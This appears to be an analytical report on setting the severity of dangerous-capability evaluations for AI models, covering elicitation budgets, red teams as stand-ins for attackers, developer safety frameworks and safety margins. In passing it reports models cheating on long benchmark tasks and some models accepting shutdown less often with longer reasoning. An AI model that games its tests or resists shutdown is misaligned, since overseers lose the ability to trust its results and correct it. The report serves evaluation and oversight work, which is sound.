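All the estimates at fixed performance depend on benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other work, which would exaggerate the price decline. Zhu's index slowed without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Nobody has published a comparable series for serious cyberattacks. An evaluator who has to choose a rate should plan for prices to fall roughly tenfold a year, and retest after eight months if the ability is near the frontier. Relying on the slow estimates would be riskier because,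 if they are wrong, people will still be using the test result after it is out of date.

The estimates also differ in which model gets cheaper. In Zhu's data, almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money, rather than from cuts to existing prices. A tenfold test of today's model therefore mostly previews what its successors will do cheaply. The 7% yearly fall in the price of the same model may be more relevant to a claim about one model on its developer's servers.

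Someone who runs open weights on their own computers benefits from cheaper chips and better software for running models, but they benefit from smaller successor models only if they switch to them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, including smaller and better-trained models, contribute about a factor of three a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the factor as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. A tenfold test would last more than five years at 1.54 and about 14 months at 6.75.

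Usual spending changes as well. If prices fall tenfold in a year and a typical user also doubles their budget, that user can buy what would cost twenty times their current budget today. Typical use would then catch up with a test run at ten times the usual budget in only about nine months. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A budget that is generous today may soon be ordinary for the strongest models.

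Extra spending also can't substitute for a year of progress in the models. Redwood Research found that time horizons kept doubling about every three months, which would be four doublings in a year, even with AI spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost. On AISI's cyber tasks, using ten times the tokens adds only about two doublings, though the two figures come from different kinds of task. An evaluator whose claim extends to next year's best models therefore has to assume a more capable model in the scenario as well as more spending.

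## How severe the scenario should be

In the invented example, putting each driver one standard deviation above its mean left a 4% chance of a worse outcome. An evaluator can't use the selection method to decide whether 4% is acceptable. The evaluator could set the limit at 1%, or could test what one particular criminal group might achieve instead of using a percentage. The evaluator could also publish results for many levels of effort and leave the choice to whoever has to act on them.

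### Match an actor, set a probability or publish the curve

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. To match an actor, an evaluator picks the strongest one in the threat model and tests the AI system with at least as much skill, money and time as that actor has. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate probabilities to do this, only to hire people with the right skills and buy the same number of tokens. Outsiders can also use the result. If six specialists with a million dollars couldn't get the system to break into a company network, a police analyst can compare that team with the groups she knows about.

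The list of actors is the weak point. A state intelligence service is stronger than any team a developer could hire, and a developer who leaves it off the list has to address it another way, for example by making the model's files very hard to steal. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the strongest actor is the developer itself. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies' own use of their models takes something like 10,000 times the computing power that the public uses. The estimate is casual, but a test at a customer's budget would clearly be too mild for this risk.

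Setting a probability means choosing an acceptable chance that the real outcome will be worse than the tested one, as Sarofim and colleagues did with their 1% threshold for climate scenarios. Only this approach puts very different risks on one scale. It also stops evaluators from combining pessimistic assumptions without noticing how unlikely the combination is. When two people disagree, they can look for the distribution responsible.

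The evaluator needs a distribution for every driver, the correlations between them, and the period the probability covers. The period matters because risk accumulates across releases. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and accepts a 5% chance that each will exceed its tested scenario. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require about 0.5% per model, which in the invented example raises the test from 115 hours to about 350. At such low probabilities, the answer also depends heavily on the correlations, which nobody has measured well.

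An evaluator can instead report the whole curve of performance against effort, because evaluators know about models but have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept. One curve can also serve several readers. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at \$100 each, 10% at \$1,000 and 25% at \$10,000. An insurer worried about amateurs can use the \$100 result, and a defence ministry can use the \$10,000 result. If prices fall tenfold, readers can move one step along the curve without ordering a new test.

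The evaluator has to test at several budgets, with more than one level of elicitation, and measure effort in a unit that readers understand. The resulting curve still ends at the greatest effort tested, so anyone worried about an attacker with more resources has to extrapolate. If the developer decides which level of effort counts, it can also abuse the method by looking at the whole curve first and then choosing the level at which its model looks safe.

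For misuse, the most workable approach is to name the actor before testing, test up to and somewhat beyond that actor's level of effort, and publish the curve of results against effort. Naming the actor first prevents evaluators from choosing a convenient point on the curve later. A probability of exceedance is a useful check on the result, but it is too sensitive to unmeasured correlations to be the only basis for a decision.

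### When a red team can stand in for an attacker

A red team is a group that a developer asks to attack the developer's own system. Redwood Research calls using a red team as a substitute for human attackers "human-bounding elicitation" and makes it part of a four-step procedure. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as successful intrusions per month, and then builds a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it. The red team gets the best performance it can on the proxy task, and the developer uses that performance to estimate a limit on the harm.

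Like any bounding adversary, the red team has to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. But even a perfect red team will set the limit too low if the proxy task leaves out the part of an attack that the model does best.

The comparison should include access and money as well as labour and skill, because better access to the model can sometimes make up for a smaller team. The amounts below are rough illustrations.

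| | Lone user | Funded group | Everyone who uses an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | one person's evenings | a dozen people working full time | thousands of people, with no end date |
| Skill | often weak in the subject or in elicitation | specialists in both | includes leading specialists in many fields |
| Access | the public product, with its safeguards | many accounts, or a stolen copy of the weights | the weights themselves, which anyone can retrain |
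| Money | hundreds or thousands of dollars | up to several million dollars | no fixed limit |
| Can one red team match it? | usually | yes, with the right specialists and budget | no |

A red team of a hundred contractors working full time for three months puts in about 52,000 hours, compared with 520 for a lone user who works ten hours a week for a year. But hours of one skill don't make up for a lack of another, so a hundred programmers can't replace one virologist. The red team has to be at least as good as the user at each skill the attack needs, or have some advantage that offsets the shortfall.

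Access often gives the developer's red team that advantage over a funded group. The developer can give the team a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and let them train it further, while the group might spend months getting past the safeguards. Developers can sometimes compare in-house and outside efforts directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal, completed in October 2026, to build an in-house method that finds at least as many ways around certain safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme.

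No team can match everyone who uses an open-weight model. If 10,000 people each spend one hour a week on better ways to use it, they put in 520,000 hours a year, ten times the hundred contractors' total. The number of people matters even more than the hours, because one person's discovery can spread to all the others. If each of 10,000 outsiders and 100 red-team members were equally likely to find the best method, the chance that an outsider found it would be $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 99%. Most of those outsiders have no interest in weapons or crime, but a general improvement in scaffolds will help a criminal too. OpenAI's test of a strengthened gpt-oss simulated one well-funded group, not this whole community.

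A developer that keeps the weights private can use the community's discoveries. Redwood Research points out that red teams and lone attackers read the same published research. A red team that repeats the test later can therefore use everything published by then, and it only has to stay ahead of an attacker who uses the same research. In effect, the developer divides a changing deployment into fixed periods and tests again for each one.

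The tests have to be frequent enough. Let $m$ be the margin left after a test, measured in doublings of the time horizon, and let $v$ be the number of doublings that better methods add each year. If the developer needs time $r$ to respond to a bad result, the interval $\Delta t$ between tests should satisfy

$$\Delta t + r \le \frac{m}{v}.$$

If the margin is one doubling, methods add one doubling a year, and responding takes one month, the developer has to test at least every 11 months. If methods improve twice as fast, the interval falls to five months. Later tests don't help once the weights are public, so the test before release has to cover everything people may do with the model for as long as they use it.

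### What the current frameworks require

Most large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they will test models and what they will do at each threshold. They revise these frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It relies on a roadmap of safety work and on risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the threats, its evidence and its safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the design as flexible. He says Anthropic has to make a strong argument every three to six months but can change the policy at any time, and he calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

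| Document | Elicitation effort | Assumed actor | Safety margin | Trigger for another test or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | depends on the argument in each risk report | the threat models in each report | depends on the argument in each risk report | a new report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | best available scaffold, highest settings, a version that rarely refuses | the adversary in the threat model, at the high end of expected skill | no number, but OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound | a major change in use, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights |
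| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | scaffolds and other aids that people are likely to add | varies by threshold, with poorly resourced people for some weapons risks | an alert level below the dangerous one | regular tests, more often if progress is using up the margin |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds and tools | the actors in each threat model, with results extrapolated to their resources | no number | at least every six months |
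| EU code of practice (July 2025) | at least the state of the art | potential misusers as well as expected users | appropriate to the risk | chosen points in development, and an updated report at least every six months for the most capable models |

Apart from Anthropic's, these documents mostly set severity by matching it to an actor. OpenAI, Microsoft and the European code all tie elicitation to what a misuser could do. The hardest part is deciding which misuser to assume, and they leave that open. "The adversary in the threat model" could be a bored student or a well-funded gang. Google DeepMind's alert level gives the clearest safety margin in the table. It should trigger before a model becomes dangerous, early enough for the warning to last until the next round of tests.

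An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had more specific rules. It let Anthropic deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It left that distance undefined, but required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The risk reports can take account of evidence that any fixed trigger would miss, but their reliability depends on the quality of their arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

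*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover the companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

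Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, by which Stelling and colleagues mean the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. So hardly any company sets severity by a probability of exceedance. Most companies also reserve discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives companies a reason to stay vague, since a promise to spend 2,000 hours on elicitation is easier to break than a promise to elicit appropriately.

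### Acting on a result that gives no upper bound

When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for chemical, biological and similar weapons.

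A simple comparison of costs explains why a developer might do this. Let $p$ be the probability that the model really is above the threshold. Let $L$ be the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe and $C$ the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous. Precaution is cheaper on average if $pL > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}.$$

If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, precaution makes sense whenever $p$ is above 1%. If it is only four times as bad, $p$ has to be above 20%. Nobody can measure $L$ well for an attack that hasn't happened, but people who disagree about a precaution can at least find out whether they disagree about the odds or about how bad each error would be.

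OpenAI went through the same process at a higher level with GPT-6 Astra, announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

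On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The August decision had put stronger protections in place while OpenAI collected the evidence. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under safeguards designed for a weaker model.

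A developer taking a precautionary approach still has to choose a severity. More effort might always reveal more ability, so the developer could truthfully say of almost any model that they can't rule out a given capability level. If that were enough to assign the level, every model would eventually end up in the top category. To avoid this, the developer has to state before the test what result would be enough to rule the level out, such as no successes in 300 attempts by a team at least as strong as the named actor.

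Anthropic has since acted on a forecast instead of a test. One of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the research and the assessment concerns one model. Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare, but outsiders have no test result to check.

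### The costs of testing too severely or too mildly

An overly severe test can keep useful models from people who need them. In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood the trigger to be a way around the safeguards, which essentially involved asking a model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Many programmers do that work to keep intruders out. Anthropic also objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround.

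That dispute was largely about a missing baseline. A severe scenario should include a run in which a weaker, publicly available model gets the same scaffold and budget. If the weaker model does just as well, withholding the stronger one will protect nobody. Riegler and colleagues show how misleading a test without this comparison can be. A pipeline built around a very small model found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the handmade parts of the pipeline, the same model found none by their strictest measure, so the original result reflected the engineers' work more than the model's.

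Scoring can exaggerate danger as well. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge rated 40% of 225 attempts to get harmful help from Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who read the responses found nothing usable. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 61% of attempts as successful and the human reader 46%. Only one person read each response, and other automated graders put Claude Sonnet 4's success rate between 2% and 12%, so its true rate may be low rather than zero. But the exaggeration clearly differs between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

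A test can also be so severe that it no longer separates one model from another. Suppose two of a developer's ten models are dangerous. If a test puts all ten above the threshold, the developer can't use it to identify those two. A milder test that flags three, including both dangerous ones, is far more useful. Readers may also mistake a severe test for a prediction, as many did with RCP8.5. If a model breaks into a network with unlimited attempts and no defenders, readers could easily conclude that AI will break into their bank.

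Testing too mildly causes no visible harm until something goes wrong. The developer releases the model with weak safeguards, and attackers discover what the testers missed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, but can't undo attacks that have already happened.

The right severity therefore depends on how easily a developer can reverse a mistake. The two suspended models were back after about three weeks, which was expensive and inconvenient, but an open-weight release that turns out to be dangerous will still be dangerous in ten years. A developer that publishes weights should test against the strongest plausible group with years to work, and add a large margin for methods not yet invented. A developer that keeps its weights private can choose a milder scenario if it tests again before the margin runs out.

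### Why a margin measured in months can shrink

People often describe a safety margin as a length of time. A developer might say that its best model is six months short of a threshold and that it will test again in six months. The statement assumes a pace of progress. If the model is $g$ points below the threshold on some capability index and new models gain $v$ points a year, the time left is

$$t = \frac{g}{v}.$$

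When the pace doubles, the same gap lasts half as long.

METR published evidence of such a change on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

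At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month margin lasts a little over three months, or between two and four months across the confidence interval. A developer that still tested every six months could have a model above the threshold for nearly three months without knowing it. To keep a margin that lasts six months, it would have to start 1.9 times as far below the threshold.

Progress also comes in jumps. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates, from rough readings of an Anthropic chart, that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the previous pace of 15.5 points a year, a six-month margin is 7.75 points, so that one release would have used it up. A developer should therefore compare its margin with the largest recent jump as well as the average pace.

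METR calls its estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the reasons. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some independent support for a faster pace, with strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. But Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, while METR thinks that most of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from using AI in research.

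The faster pace applies to new models. Rapid progress in later models doesn't make a model that Anthropic released last year more capable, and its margin shrinks only as people find better ways to use it. Those methods may also improve faster if better models help write the scaffolds, but METR's figure doesn't measure that. A developer should therefore keep separate margins for the models it has released and the ones it is about to build.

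Margins should also be stated in points or doublings and converted to months using the latest pace. Outsiders may struggle with this conversion because the estimate of 1.9 includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Without the newest of them, the figure was about 1.7. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A regulator who wants to know how many months a margin will last may therefore have to ask the developer for the pace. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over tests of a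 single model at release, at least for risks from misaligned models, and such an assessment could give the regulator a more independent figure.

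## Where the argument from a high-end test can fail

A model stays below the threshold in a high-end scenario, and its developer concludes that it will not exceed that level in use. The conclusion needs six premises:

1. Increasing capability, elicitation or exposure never makes the outcome milder.
2. One scale of severity puts all the scenarios in order.
3. The ranges for the three drivers contain the values that will occur in use.
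4. The test can register a result above the threshold.
5. The test tasks stand for the real harm.
6. The model performed as well as it could.

If the model performed as well as it could on tasks that resemble the harm, and the test could have detected a dangerous result, then the tested scenario is below the threshold. Because of how the scenarios are ordered, the same finding also holds for every combination the tested scenario covers, and according to the ranges, real use falls among those combinations.

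The developer has to be much surer of each premise than of the conclusion. A developer who is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only $0.95^6$, or 74%, sure that all six hold. To be 95% sure of all six, the developer has to be more than 99% sure of each. If a premise is false, the developer has no argument that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

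### When more reasoning makes a model worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One question mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant puzzles about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting numbers.

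DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors. This drop appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. A confused model may write more, so the extra length could be a result of the confusion rather than the cause of the mistakes. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

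Better elicitation can remove most of the effect. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, which correlated at 0.73 with real grades, and more to sleep and stress. Putting eight or sixteen solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and the largest reasoning budgets were around 16,000 tokens, compared with 50 million in AISI's cyber tests. The study is therefore poor evidence that large budgets usually hurt. But the premise is that more exposure *never* makes the outcome milder, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it.

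The premise can be repaired for human misuse, because a token budget is a limit and nobody has to use all of it. If $S(T)$ is the score with $T$ tokens, somebody who can afford $T$ tokens can obtain

$$\bar{S}(T) = \max_{T' \le T} S(T'),$$

which never falls as $T$ increases. An evaluator who tests only the largest budget measures $S(T)$ and may miss a better result at a smaller one. Testing several budgets and keeping the best score comes closer to $\bar{S}(T)$, as long as the evaluator confirms the choice on held-out tasks. Two budgets may not be enough. On one set of logic puzzles, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 rose, fell and rose again as its reasoning budget grew.

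McFadyen and colleagues partly used this fix in the AISI study of larger budgets. They capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, and let the model make many more calls.

The argument can also fail for capability and elicitation, because newer models do worse than older ones on some tasks and an elaborate scaffold can do worse than a plain one. An evaluator can add a few runs with an older model and a basic scaffold to look for such cases.

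Taking the best score assumes that somebody chooses the budget to suit their purpose, but there may be nobody choosing it when the concern is what a model does on its own. Gema and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would behave, but because the direction of the change differs between models, an evaluator has to test short and long reasoning separately and report the worse result.

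### Two routes that need different skills

An intruder can get into a company's network by finding a flaw in its software or by persuading an employee to give up a password. Suppose one model scores 9 out of 10 for finding flaws and 3 for persuasion, while another scores 4 and 8, so neither is more capable overall. The evaluator gives the first model an excellent scaffold and 50 million tokens, and it fails to find a flaw. That was a severe test, but it provides no evidence about whether either model could talk an employee into helping.

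With $m$ routes to the same harm, the severity of a scenario is the severity of its worst route:

$$h = \max(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_m).$$

To claim that $h$ is below the threshold, the evaluator needs evidence about every term, because making the test of $h_1$ ten times as demanding doesn't lower $h_2$.

Performance can vary widely within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone on the company's research succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of the spread, but anyone who had seen only the monitoring figure would have greatly overestimated the agents' success at coding.

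Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. If he is right, going from a one-hour time horizon to two hours may be a much smaller improvement than going from 64 hours to 128, although both are one doubling. Evaluators who substitute a doubling of elicitation for a doubling of capability are assuming that the two are equal.

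For coverage, the evaluator only has to know which of two scenarios is worse, not by how much. Running neighbouring scenarios lets the evaluator compare them directly, which can reveal a bad exchange rate even if Lewis is right about the units.

Different skills tend to improve together, which supports using a single scale. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had measured. So a general score predicts results that it doesn't directly measure. However, both scales rely heavily on tasks that software can check. The correlation also describes typical models, but evaluators have to worry about atypical ones, such as a model whose developer trained it intensively for one skill. A single scale is a reasonable assumption within one route,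 but a claim that covers several routes needs a severe test of each, and it still leaves out any route that nobody thought to test.

### Techniques outside the range

An evaluator usually sets the range for elicitation from past gains, and a technique that nobody has invented contributes nothing to those figures.

Experienced forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, and only the bottom of its range reaches his forecast. METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff explains why it was no longer plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. The staff member's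 new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, more than two doublings higher.

The new estimates could also be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations. The cause of the acceleration is disputed too. METR attributes most of it to AI-assisted research, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If spending is the main cause, progress may slow when investors become more cautious. If AI is speeding up its own development, next year's range should be wider and higher than this year's.

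An evaluator can't put an unknown technique inside the range, but can limit how long the claim has to survive one. Suppose techniques large enough to use up the whole safety margin appear at random, on average once every four years. The chance that none appears within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/4}.$$

Suppose that techniques big enough to exhaust the margin appear at a constant average rate of one every four years. The chance that none appears is then 88% over six months and 47% over three years. To be 95% sure that none will appear, the evaluator would have to let the claim expire after about two and a half months. A larger margin helps because fewer techniques are big enough to exhaust it. Nobody knows the true rate, but at any constant rate a three-year claim is weaker than a six-month claim based on the same test.

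If a model's weights are private, the developer can also repeat the test when researchers publish a new technique, which helps if most criminals are slower to adopt it. The developer gets no warning about a technique that its inventors keep secret.

### Tasks too short for the model

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The method needs long tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the data don't show where the model stops succeeding.

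In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Newer models soon reached the top of that range too. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

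For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warns on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then available. If the threshold were 128 hours, as in the earlier invented example, a model with a 40-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon could both solve nearly every task in the set, and the evaluator couldn't tell which was above the threshold.

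Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the benchmark still has plenty of room at higher standards of reliability. He argues that Mythos Preview reached the top only because METR requires 50% success, and that it would fall well short at 80% or 95%. Naam supports this point by giving the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Marcus's answer is good for a company deciding whether to rely on the model. It is less useful for assessing misuse risk, because an attacker who can try again may be satisfied with 10% success, and the length of task that the model completes 10% of the time is even further beyond the end of the test.

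Cheating can also make the result of a high-end test ambiguous. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, succeeds honestly in 7, cheats in 6 and fails in 7. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 65% if cheating counts as success. When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should either close the loophole and repeat the attempt or count the cheating attempt as a success.

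The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who completed each task and uses an estimate when nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 56 hours could really be 128. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, but a claim that a model is below a threshold depends on that model's horizon.

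METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which looks at abilities that matter for automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

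These additions raise the ceiling of the test but don't remove the uncertainty. Newsroom America describes the new lengths as estimates, and measuring them again would be expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs. On open-ended work, the score also depends on judges, who may fail to recognise a good idea that looks unfamiliar.

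Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by not trying to measure the horizon. To support a claim that a model is below a threshold, they need only show that it fails a set of tasks slightly harder than the threshold. They also need proof that the tasks are possible, because any model would fail an impossible task. A person or a stronger model can provide this proof by completing each task under the same conditions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardened network, but newer models did, which proves that the task was possible.

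### Test tasks and the harm they stand for

Hong and colleagues (2026) came much closer to real conditions than an automated test can. They ran a randomised trial in a biology laboratory with 153 novices, some of whom could use language models from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. About four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%).

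A further analysis, which combined the results of the individual tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two estimates point in opposite directions but are compatible, because a result based on nine successes in total is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate handicap.

The trial's data fit reasonably well with AI cutting novices' success rate by a quarter, and also with AI more than doubling it, so they don't establish that AI is no help to novices. An evaluator who wants an upper bound has to use the top of the interval and say that the models probably made success on a typical task no more than about 2.6 times as likely.

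The effect on a whole project could still be large. Suppose 20% of unaided novices succeed at a typical task and a project needs three such tasks in a row. If the tasks are independent, $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the novices complete the project. If the success rate on each task is 2.62 times as high, 14% complete it. This is a crude worst case because it assumes the top of the interval for all three tasks, but the trial can't rule it out with much confidence.

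A larger trial would give a tighter bound. On a logarithmic scale, the width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants. If the central estimate stayed at 1.4, lowering the top of the interval from 2.62 to 2 would take about three times as many participants, or around 470.

Even a perfect result would apply only to similar users and models. Experts might gain less from AI because they already know the methods, or more because they can spot its mistakes. A model released a year later may give better advice. The trial therefore can't bound how much today's models would help novices, let alone a specialist group.

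Automated tests can also overstate what AI systems can do in practice. Naam compares benchmark results with the work that AI does inside two companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Models can still complete some longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

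Part of Naam's gap comes from the units. METR measures the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the system may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about 4 and 3. Anyone who states a threshold in hours of human work therefore has to specify the kind of worker, such as a generally skilled programmer or an expert who knows the system.

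The best reply to doubts about proxy tasks is that if benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice, a low score should give a cautious upper bound on their ability. This may be right for AI research, but it doesn't automatically apply to crime. An intruder can try fifty companies and concentrate on the weakest, while a researcher has to solve the problem at hand. A human accomplice can also take over the one step at which the model always fails.

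Evaluators need to establish whether the automated test overestimates or underestimates success for each route. They could run a small realistic trial alongside it with the same models and compare the results. If the automated test gave the higher success rate across several models, they could use it with more confidence between trials.

### Whether the model did its best

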